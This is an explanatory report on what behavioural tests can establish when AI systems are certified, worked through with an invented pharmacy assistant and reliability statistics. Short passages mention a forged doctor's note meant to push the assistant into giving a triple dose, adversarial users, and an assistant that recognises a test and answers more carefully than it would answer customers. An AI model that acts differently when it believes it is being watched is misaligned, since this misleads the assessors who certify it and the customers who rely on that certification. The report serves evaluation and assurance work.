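# What behavioural testing can and cannot establish about AI systems in product certification

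## What does certification claim, and where does behavioural testing come in?

In product certification, an independent body examines evidence about a product and states in writing that the product meets a set of requirements. Buyers and governments have long relied on certification or similar procedures for electrical goods, radio transmitters and food, and regulators are now working out how to use it for AI systems. Much of the evidence about an AI system comes from behavioural tests, which judge a system only by how it responds to inputs. How much a good result proves depends on what the certificate claims and how the test relates to that claim.

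In an invented example, a pharmacy chain wants to put an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about medicines, such as how much to take, what not to combine and when to see a doctor. The assistant runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on text to produce text. Before launch, a test team holds 1,000 conversations with it. A grader (the person, rule or model that decides whether a response passes) checks every answer and finds none dangerous. The chain now wants to tell its customers, and perhaps a regulator, that the assistant is safe.

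### From requirement to certificate

Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's international standard *Conformity assessment* (2020). It defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that a product or other object fulfils specified requirements, and a specified requirement as a stated need or expectation. The definition does not mention safety, so conformity assessment covers safety only if the stated requirements do, and they may not. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a coffee pot. If the buyer cares about electrical safety, a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element is the wrong standard, however well the pot meets it.

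The same primer sets out the steps. Someone states a requirement, for instance that the assistant must never recommend more than the licensed maximum dose. An assessor gathers evidence, and a reviewer decides whether it demonstrates that the product meets the requirement. If it does, a responsible body issues a statement saying so, and may repeat some of the checks at intervals to keep the statement valid, which is called surveillance. A test report, like the pharmacy's 1,000 conversations, is part of the evidence. It contains no verdict on the product as a whole, so a reviewer still has to decide whether the product meets the requirement.

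Assessors gather evidence in several ways, including testing, inspection and auditing. Testing determines a characteristic of the product by a set procedure, such as putting a water pipe under pressure until it leaks. Inspection relies more on professional judgement, and Carnahan and Phelps note that its findings generally apply only to the items inspected or the batch they came from. In an audit, the assessor collects records and other information and compares them with criteria fixed beforehand. An assessor could test the pharmacy assistant by sending it questions. A pharmacist could inspect it by reading its standing instructions and its list of approved sources, and someone could conduct an audit by checking the company's records of how it trained and corrected the assistant.

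The terms also depend on who vouches for the result. ISO/IEC call the statement a declaration when the maker issues it, and certification when a body independent of both maker and user does. An outside consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under its control still counts as the maker, which matters when an AI developer hires outside testers on its own terms. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, has four levels of independence, from a team that assesses its own work to an external party with no commercial dependence on the outcome. A certifier that fears losing a client if it fails the product would arguably fall short of the top level but still count as independent under the ISO/IEC definition. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a series of posts by RTAU, a British government unit, warns that certifiers may approve products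 that do not comply, and that a race to the bottom among certifiers would make this more common.

Carnahan and Phelps say self-declaration generally suits products whose failures have minor consequences, or markets with real penalties and a working way to remove bad products from sale. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, lists high risk from non-compliance among the reasons to use a third-party laboratory. An assistant that could talk someone into an overdose is a poor candidate for self-declaration because its failures could be serious, although the pharmacy could switch it off within minutes.

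In type approval, best known from motor vehicles, a public authority examines a specimen of a design, approves the type, and lets the maker sell further units as long as they match the specimen. American radio transmitters go through a similar process. The Federal Communications Commission requires a certificate from a private body it has approved, and that body must later check samples from the supplier or the market. Copies of a program match the specimen perfectly until the developer replaces the model behind them, which can happen overnight and to every copy at once.

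A certificate can also cover the company rather than the product. Management-system certification, such as certification to the quality standard ISO 9001, attests that an organisation has documented its procedures and follows them. The National Research Council's *Standards, Conformity Assessment, and Trade* (1995) distinguishes product certifiers from registrars of quality systems. The pharmacy could hold a management certificate, log every complaint and sign off every change, and still release an assistant that doubles the dose of a blood thinner.

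Whichever route a product takes, the final statement provides assurance but is not in itself a legal guarantee. Whether the law requires certification is a separate question. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, describes voluntary certification of AI systems as helpful to buyers and mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing. It says that requiring the latter for every AI system would be impractical.

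### What a behavioural test looks at

For conventional software and hardware, an assessor can often rely on proof, which is stronger evidence than testing. Engineers can model such a system as a set of states and permitted moves between them, then prove that no sequence of moves ends in a forbidden state. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that the behaviour of neural networks can only be tested, and that testing can reveal defects but never prove that none remain. This is slightly too strong, since researchers have proved narrow properties of small networks. But nobody has a method for proving that a system "gives no dangerous advice about medicines", so the argument holds for a product like the pharmacy assistant.

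A sensible assessor would also want evidence from outside behavioural testing. Some of it concerns the system's design. For example, a separate piece of ordinary code might block any answer that contains a dose above the licensed maximum, and an engineer can check that code line by line. Other evidence concerns the development process, such as who chose the training data and who reviewed the errors. Interpretability researchers also study the activations inside a network to find out what information it carries and uses. Behavioural testing uses none of this evidence. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), testers observe only the interactions that a finite protocol produces, so they can find failures and put bounds on how often the system misbehaves within that protocol, but they do not measure its behaviour outside it.

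Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, use "behavioural test" more narrowly, for tests that recover how an AI agent reaches its results, as distinct from benchmarks. In the wide sense a benchmark is also a behavioural test, but their objection to scores still applies, because systems with the same score can work differently. They cite work on robot control in which a controller that could only switch fully on or fully off matched conventional controllers on standard benchmarks, though its jerky commands could do damage on physical hardware. Similarly, two pharmacy assistants could both finish a test with no dangerous answers, one because it asks about other medicines before it replies and the other because it sends every customer to a doctor.

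Tests and examinations of AI systems come in four main forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that the developer or any outside researcher can run. It yields a pass rate, the share of items on which the grader judged the behaviour acceptable. In red-teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make the system fail. Developers use their own staff, contractors or government institutes for this. The search produces a list of failures and often an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that brought out the forbidden behaviour under a stated budget and grading rule. An audit examines the system, its records or its maker against criteria and reports a finding on each criterion. It may involve no new tests. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), for example, defines its kind of audit as a structured assessment of whether available evidence supports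 a claim. Conformity testing follows a procedure that a standard or regulation prescribes. The maker chooses neither the requirement nor the method, and the laboratory reports whether the product met the requirement.

### Five claims a result may have to support

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) sorts safety claims by their logical form, because evidence that settles one form can leave another unsettled. It distinguishes claims that a system can do something, claims about how often it does so, and claims that the rate stays within a bound or on the right side of a threshold. Product approval also relies on claims that a system cannot do something and claims that pressure will not change what it does. All five can be made about the pharmacy assistant, but the same 1,000 clean conversations support some of them much better than others.

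| Claim | As the pharmacy might put it | What the 1,000 conversations contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: it can do X | "It can spot a dangerous combination of medicines." | One correct warning settles it, under the conditions of the test |
| Prevalence: it does X this often | "Hardly any of our customers will get dangerous advice." | An estimate with a margin, if the test conversations resemble customers' own |
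| Threshold: it does X less often than a limit | "Fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000 goes dangerously wrong." | Enough for a limit of 1 in 100, too few for 1 in 1,000 |
| Inability: it cannot do X | "It cannot explain how to take a fatal overdose." | Next to nothing |
| Robustness: pressure does not change X | "It gives the same dose however hard the customer pushes." | Nothing, unless some of the conversations applied the pressure |

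Existence claims are easy to prove, whether they help or hurt the maker's case. One dangerous answer proves that the assistant can give one, so testing is much better at refuting safety than at establishing it.

For a threshold claim, *R-BED* requires the assessor to set the highest tolerable failure rate before the test starts. The claim counts as supported only if the upper end of the statistical uncertainty range is at or below that limit. At 95% confidence and with no failures, a limit of 1 in 10 takes 29 trials and a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. If the result is too weak, the claim is "unresolved", which *R-BED* distinguishes from "refuted" and warns against reading as "safe". The pharmacy's test found no failures, but against a limit of 1 in 1,000 its claim would be unresolved.

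The claim that a system is unable to do something is different, and more conversations of the same kind barely help to establish it. Kaur (2026) explains why in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If an assistant can produce fatal instructions but does so only on rare prompts, an ordinary test is almost as likely to come out clean as it would be for an assistant that lacks the ability, so a clean result hardly favours either possibility. Cherep and colleagues draw the same caution from the study of animal minds, where researchers have more than once concluded that an animal lacked a capacity when the real problem was a badly designed experiment.

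A robustness claim compares a system's behaviour under two conditions, so it has to specify what changes between them. Otherwise, "robust" could mean only that the system handles spelling mistakes. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* calls for a specific claim before anyone judges the evidence, including a threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do) where an attacker is involved.

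"Safe to launch" is not one of the five, because it combines a measured rate with a prediction about future customers and a judgement that the benefit is worth the remaining risk. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends splitting such claims until each step is visible, and separating the empirical claim from the decision, since a valid measurement does not determine which policy to choose. One report may cover both the pharmacist's count of dangerous answers and the official's decision about how many are tolerable, but these are different jobs.

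### Between "it passed" and "it is safe in use"

Six things can make the pharmacy's test result a poor guide to its customers' safety: the sample of test cases, the grading, adversarial users, how the assistant perceives the test material, whether it recognises that it is being tested, and changes after the test. A longer test of the same kind reduces only part of the sampling problem.

If a system gets through 1,000 test conversations without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence, and that figure holds only for conversations like the ones in the test. Test prompts can be unlike real ones. Kaur compared two widely used safety benchmarks with 9,089 queries from real users and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and Kaur points out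 that the benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers send.

The failure rate also depends on the grader. Somebody had to decide what "dangerous" means, and a stricter grader will find a higher failure rate in the same answers. A grader with no pharmacy training may well pass a fluent reply that leaves out an interaction with grapefruit juice. The pharmacy's test also lacks an adversary, because the testers asked the questions a customer would ask. A teenager determined to get an overdose recipe would ask different questions and keep asking.

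Perception is easier to overlook. Suppose a test conversation includes a photograph of a forged doctor's note urging a triple dose, and the assistant passes by giving the normal dose. If it could not read the handwriting, the test did not show that it can resist such a note, and a later version that reads handwriting better may obey it. The opposite problem arises when an assistant recognises the conversation as a test and answers more carefully than it would answer a customer. The assessor may not be able to tell from behaviour alone which of these happened because, as *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues, tests can show that a system tells two situations apart but cannot in general show that it does not.

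Last, a test result can go out of date when the developer updates the model, the pharmacy rewrites the instructions or a regulator withdraws a medicine. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists eight assumptions behind test results, including that a description of the system stays valid throughout its working life and that a component behaves the same once it is built into something larger. Changes to the pharmacy's assistant could break both assumptions in an afternoon. Surveillance is the traditional remedy, but it has to keep pace with the product, and RTAU observe from cybersecurity that the more detailed a certificate is, the sooner it may cease to hold. A certificate for the exact version tested would give customers the most information, but it would lapse with the next update.

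## What does a pass rate say about failures in use?

Suppose the pharmacy assistant gave no dangerous answers in 1,000 test conversations, and customers use exactly the version that was tested. It may still give dangerous answers, but too rarely for one to have appeared in the test. How rare we can conclude they are depends on the number of test conversations and on a few assumptions, and the assumptions usually matter more.

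### What a clean test rules out

Call the true rate of dangerous conversations p. Each conversation then has a probability of 1 − p of going well. If the conversations are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds for another, the probability that all n of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a clean test a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, testers who want 95% confidence reject every value of p for which a clean test has a probability below 5%. The largest value they cannot reject solves

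(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So p is at most about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 conversations without a failure, the bound is 0.30%.

A rate of 0.30% would mean about 3,000 dangerous conversations in a million customer conversations. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. If the testers had found two dangerous conversations instead of none, the observed rate would be only 0.2%, but the same kind of calculation, using the probability of two failures or fewer, would raise the bound to about 0.63%, or 6,300 in a million.

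Drug-safety researchers routinely do this calculation. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients on the drug because zero liver problems among them would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can give an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has. Similarly, a short test of an excellent assistant gives an upper bound well above its real failure rate.

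The 5% chance of error also matters if the developer can repeat the test. At a true failure rate of 0.30%, one test in twenty shows no failures by chance. A developer who tests ten versions with this failure rate, each on 1,000 fresh conversations, has a 40% chance that at least one passes without a failure. If the regulator sees only that test, the 95% confidence level in the report is wrong.

### Conversations that resemble one another

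To produce 1,000 test conversations, testers will probably write 50 templates and fill in each one 20 ways, changing the medicine or the customer's age. If the assistant mishandles one conversation from a template, it will probably mishandle others from it, so the twentieth conversation adds less information than the first.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They divide the sample size by a "design effect" of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 1,000 conversations give about as much information as 95 independent ones.

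| Correlation within a template | Effective number of conversations | Upper bound at 95% | Possible dangerous conversations in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.87% | 8,700 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.1% | 31,000 |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |

A cruder calculation gives nearly the same answer for a correlation of 0.5. If some templates are faulty, and the assistant fails half of the conversations built on a faulty one, twenty tries would almost certainly expose such a template. The test then amounts to 50 draws from all the templates the testers might have written, with no faulty ones found. Up to 5.8% of those templates could still be faulty, which gives a failure rate of up to 2.9%. Other patterns of overlap with the same correlation give smaller upper limits, in some cases near 0.6%, so the design effect is a rough correction. The correlation also cannot be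 estimated from a test with no failures, because every verdict is the same. The assessor has to take it from an earlier test that did produce failures, or assume a cautious value.

Counting the wrong unit causes a similar error. If each conversation contains five answers, the pharmacy could report 5,000 clean answers and claim a bound of 0.06%, but later answers in a conversation depend on earlier ones. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, notes that outcomes can also be linked when requests share a user, a set of retrieved documents or a cache. Zhao argues that an assessor must decide what counts as one trial, and what the system resets between trials, before counting anything.

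### What the grader misses

The bound assumes that the grader recognises every dangerous answer. If the grader catches 80% of them and misses the rest at random, failures appear in the results at a rate of 0.8p. The test limits that rate to 0.30%, so p could be as high as 0.375%. Also accounting for the 50 templates and a correlation of 0.5 raises the bound to 3.9%.

The small addition of 0.075 of a percentage point assumes that the misses are random, but in practice they follow a pattern. A grader who does not know about grapefruit juice will miss every failure that involves it, whether the test covers 1,000 conversations or 100,000. *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* (Ammann, Brilliant and Knight, 1992) showed that testers may not be able to raise their confidence in a failure bound as high as they like unless they make very strong assumptions about how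 well they detect errors. Ammann and his colleagues thought real projects were unlikely to meet those assumptions.

Developers now often use a second language model as the grader. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tests how much such models' verdicts depend on the wording of the safety policy they apply. The models received records of AI agents' actions and a written policy, which was then reworded. Three human annotators had to agree that the rewording preserved the policy's meaning. Weng and colleagues first measured how often verdicts flipped when a model received the identical prompt again. For the four small models in the main experiment, this happened in 0.7% to 6.8% of comparisons.

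Rewording the policy flipped more verdicts. Changing sentence structure, such as from active to passive voice, flipped a further 10.4% of Gemini-3-Flash's verdicts. Moving the policy's exceptions from individual clauses to a section at the front flipped a further 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts. Depending on the model, 18% to 43% of all flips occurred under equivalent policies on cases that human annotators had found clear. Weng and colleagues treat this range as an upper limit, since moving an exception can change which rule stands out. Rewording caused no extra flips in GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger judge, although 31% of its flips were still on clear cases.

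The study's sample contained far more ambiguous cases than its main source does, so a pharmacy's grader might change its verdicts less often. But the pharmacy is trying to establish a failure rate of a few in 1,000. A grader that changes its verdict on 1% of conversations would change it on ten in a test of 1,000, and recording two failures instead of none is enough to double the upper bound on the failure rate. Whether the report lists any failures could therefore depend on where someone put the exceptions in the grading instructions.

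### Whose failure rate is it?

The calculation treats the test conversations as a random sample from some population, and the bound applies only to that population. For the bound to apply to customers' use of the product, testers have to sample from the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs and conditions the product will meet in use. If they sample from a different population, a larger test only makes the figure more precise for that population.

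If 20 of the 1,000 test conversations were about children's doses and none of them failed, the failure rate on that subject could still be as high as 14%. If a fifth of real customers ask about children's doses, that subject alone could produce 28 dangerous conversations in every 1,000, more than nine times the headline bound. An assessor can correct for such a mismatch by weighting the results, but only if the test contains some conversations of each kind.

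A system can also fail more often for some people than for others. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. At those rates, someone whose questions were nine-tenths the first kind would get right answers 87% of the time, and someone with the opposite mix 59%. These mixes are invented, but the pharmacy's customers do differ. If the assistant fails 1% of the time for the tenth of customers who write in a second language and never for anyone else, its average failure rate is 0.1%, which is not the rate for either group.

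Wording can also make the failure rate in use differ from the pass rate, because a system may handle the same request differently when customers phrase it differently. Zhao calls the share of acceptable results across such variants "local probabilistic robustness". Sclar and colleagues, whom Zhao cites, found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. This shows that format can matter, but estimating a failure rate also requires knowing how often customers use each format.

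Many test sets deliberately differ from ordinary use because their makers want to find faults. That is a sensible way to improve a product, but the number of faults found is a bad guide to how often users will meet one. Zhao cites Edward Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A pharmacy assistant that fails 2% of a very hard test set might therefore be safer in use than one that passes an easy set.

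In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) set three requirements for a valid test: a definition of the application domain precise enough to draw random samples from, minimum performance requirements that follow from the risks, and testing on fresh, independent samples. They reject fixed test sets for certification because nobody could rule out that information from the set had reached the developers and, through them, influenced the training. They also accept that no formula can describe all of a product's future inputs, and ask instead for a written procedure for gathering samples. The pharmacy, for example, could take every hundredth question that customers sent to its staff last year. Those questions would be far better than invented ones, though people may well ask a machine things they would not ask a pharmacist.

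### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three uses only the test results, and its 95% is not the probability that the failure rate is below 0.30%. To get that probability, an assessor has to start from a prior, a statement of how likely each possible failure rate was before the test, and update it with the results. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas for doing this with software, which combine the results of random tests with information about the input distribution and prior assumptions about the failure probability.

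The simplest prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean tests, the expected failure rate is then 1/(n + 2). For the pharmacy's 1,000 clean tests, that is about 1 in 1,000, with a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.30%. The probability that the next m conversations will all be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 clean conversations, the chance that the next 1,000 will all be clean is therefore about 50%, and the chance for the next 10,000 is about 1 in 11.

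A more favourable prior gives a stronger result. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95%, the pharmacy would need a prior worth about 2,000 extra clean conversations. Tests of the previous version could count towards that prior only if the new version fails no more often than the old one, and Zhao cites work showing that ChatGPT's behaviour changed substantially between versions a few months apart.

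A complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, is also hard to defend. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Kizito Salako and other reliability researchers have worked on a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs they can justify. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that the method then uses whichever prior fitting those beliefs is least favourable to the claim.

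In a simple case, the assessor has a prior confidence c that the failure rate is no higher than some good value g, and wants to know whether it is below a less demanding limit b. The least favourable prior makes good systems as bad as the belief allows, with a rate of exactly g, and puts bad systems only just above b, where a test is least likely to catch them. After n clean tests the confidence that the rate is within the limit is

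c(1 − g)ⁿ / [c(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Suppose the pharmacy's assessor is 90% confident, before any testing, that the assistant goes wrong in at most 1 conversation in 10,000. After 1,000 clean conversations, the assessor can be at least 96% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The rule of three would require about 3,000 clean conversations for a comparable claim, so the pharmacy needs much less testing because of the prior evidence. But the assessor started at 90%, and the test added only six points. With a prior confidence of 50%, the same test would bring the assessor to 71%.

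An assessor who uses this method therefore needs evidence for the 90%. For conventional software, that evidence might include the design, the code reviews and the record of similar products. There is less such evidence for a language model. If a separate piece of ordinary code blocks doses above the licensed maximum, checking that code can justify high confidence that the system won't allow overdoses, but not that it will avoid bad combinations of medicines or recognise symptoms that should send the customer to a doctor.

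*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* extends the method to tests whose outcomes depend on one another, so the assessor need not assume independence. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, also extends the method, deriving the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future. That probability is closer to what a pharmacy wants to know than a bound on a rate.

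### A public limit and a statistical certificate

None of these calculations determines how many dangerous conversations are acceptable. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that AI regulation has left this question unanswered, and propose a certificate that requires an answer. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the domain of inputs the certificate will cover, including the variations in phrasing or sensor noise that the system must tolerate. The developer measures the system only after these are set. R-BED also requires a limit in advance, but the assessor sets it, whereas Levy and Perl want it to come from public deliberation.

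For the measurement, they use two existing methods, which Levy helped to develop. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) starts from a single input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many random variations of it within the permitted range. It runs each variation through the network and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If they do not, it transforms them and checks again. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how likely a random variation is to push the network's confidence in a wrong answer past a set threshold.

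gRoMA extends this from one input to a whole category. It draws random inputs from the category, applies RoMA to each one that the network classifies correctly, averages the scores and adds a margin for sampling error. Inputs that the network gets wrong without any variation do not enter the average, so an assessor would have to count those separately.

RoMA can estimate lower failure rates than the rule of three because it assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. If the threshold lies five standard deviations above the average score, a normal distribution gives a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million of crossing it. Without an assumption about the distribution's shape, that probability could be as high as 1 in 26. The check for normality relies mostly on scores near the middle, because a sample contains few or none as far out as the threshold. Levy and Perl accept that the formal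 guarantee fails when the scores are not normally distributed, and that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

The margin that gRoMA adds makes low failure rates hard to certify in practice. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of bounded scores and is therefore very conservative. To certify a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, a developer would need about 1.5 million inputs, each with its own set of variations, even if the network never failed. Certifying the rate of one failure in a billion that Levy and Perl borrow from aviation would take more than 10¹⁸ inputs. They describe how an automatic braking system could go through the procedure but report no measurements from one.

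The certificate also doesn't cover malicious attacks. RoMA treats failures as random events, as aviation does with equipment faults, but an attacker looks for the worst variation and uses it. A certified AI pharmacy assistant could handle typing errors well and still fail when a customer deliberately tries to trick it.

RoMA's use with language models is limited so far. When researchers made random single-character changes to imitate typing errors, the confidence scores often failed the normality check even after the transformation. Levy and Perl give two cases in which the estimates were still close: 94.44% against a true value of 94.61%, and 93.94% against 93.84%. But the second estimate was too optimistic, and the first was off by 0.17 of a percentage point, which is larger than a limit of 1 in 1,000. They suggest choosing variations that do produce normally distributed scores, such as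 replacing words with others of similar meaning. The certificate would then cover synonyms but not the typing errors that customers make. RoMA also needs a set of possible answers with a confidence for each, which free-text advice about medicines does not have.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test that asks each question once can't show how much the answers vary. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an answer that was safe once may be dangerous the next time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures consistency across repeated runs separately from accuracy. An assistant that always fails on the same 1% of questions has the same average failure rate as one that fails on every question 1% of the time, but the pharmacy could fix the first by finding those questions.

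Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation to predict failures that did not occur in the test. For each test question, they estimate the probability that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour, called the elicitation probability. This might be 1 in 200 for a question that received a safe answer in the test. They convert these probabilities to scores, the highest of which should, according to extreme value theory, fall near a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of questions expected in use.

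A failure that is very unlikely on any one question can be likely across many. If a million customers each ask a question with a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer, the chance that at least one of them gets such an answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated large pools of requests, made forecasts from a small part of each pool, and checked the forecasts against the rest. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts for the single riskiest request came that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the others missed by a lot. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler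 method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

For the pharmacy, a forecast from 1,000 conversations to a million would cover three orders of magnitude, the largest range Jones and colleagues tested. They drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, so their experiments do not show what happens when customers' questions differ from the testers'. In most of the experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because this takes much less work than sampling and grading many answers. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, their predictions of when the riskiest request would draw out a harmful answer more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the work, producing harmful answers more often than normal and then correcting for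 that in the estimate.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) identifies two conditions for the straight-line forecast to hold. The highest scores must stay on the line up to the scale of use, and the test questions must include the kinds that will score highest in use. The second condition is easy to violate. If one customer in 10,000 asks about a rare transplant medicine, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of containing no such question, yet about 100 of a million customers will ask one. If the test misses these questions, the line is based only on what other customers ask, and the forecast may be far too low. In one of the paper's comparisons, which used natural prompts, the highest scores in the larger set lay above the line.

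Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, try to estimate the probability of much rarer events, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Their method searches the network's activations for states that would produce the unwanted output, so it goes beyond behavioural testing and requires access that an outside tester may not have. So far they have applied it to small models with up to four layers, where the unwanted output is a single token (a word or part of one). Their method often came closer to the true probability, but an older method that tends to overestimate did better when they penalised underestimates heavily, as a regulator worried about overdoses presumably would.

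## How do safety-critical industries approve products that tests cannot prove safe?

Some products must have failure rates so low that no test before launch could confirm them. Aviation and other industries encountered this problem in software decades ago. They now approve such products based on a mixture of evidence, of which tests are only one part.

### The limits of failure-free running

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the most frequently quoted target as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour in civil aircraft, or one in a billion hours. Even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems that could cause one. By the rule of three, supporting this target at 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours without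 a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single unit.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, uses an even stricter requirement, a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure over a ten-hour mission. A single unit failing at that rate would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

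Developers run a program until it fails, repair the fault and run it again. Statisticians use the times between failures to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. Butler and Finelli fitted one of these "reliability growth" models to an experimental program that still failed on about 8 inputs in 10,000 after six repairs. At ten inputs a second, the ten-hour requirement allows about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. The model predicted that the program would meet this requirement after 23 repairs, but that finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar slowdown in a real command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later faults take longer to find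 and repairing them improves the program less.

Redundancy works well for hardware. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands, and their failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands. Engineers have tried the same with software by asking separate teams to write separate versions. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which this made systems more reliable, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. A pharmacy that uses a second language model to check the first should expect something similar, because both may well get a question about a rare drug interaction wrong.

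Evidence about the development process helps only modestly. Suppose a company's method has produced ten sufficiently reliable products in ten attempts, and the assessor began with no opinion about the method. The expected chance that the next product will also be reliable enough is then 11 in 12, and the remaining 1 in 12 is far larger than one in a billion. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Adding a long test without failures to a good process record would raise the assessor's confidence further, but not dramatically. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to validate ultra-high reliability in complex software.

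This conclusion does not cover every product. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least some cases, and that those who only follow a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli's figures suggest that this might be possible for systems that receive inputs slowly. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli exclude such systems because a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second. A pharmacy assistant is closer to the slow system, since its developer can run thousands of conversations at once.

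For the pharmacy, generating test conversations is easier than grading them. Supporting a limit of one dangerous conversation in a million requires about 3 million conversations with no dangerous ones, and pharmacists who spent two minutes on each would need about 50 working years in total to grade them.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock did the equivalent calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, and about 96 people would be expected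 to die over that distance at the 2013 rate. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars do no worse on injuries. Test driving before launch can therefore provide useful evidence about injuries and crashes, but very little about deaths.

The 400-year figure depends on the size of the fleet. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years, and a contributor to the online discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* called the figure silly for this reason. But a company would have that many cars on the road only after launching its product.

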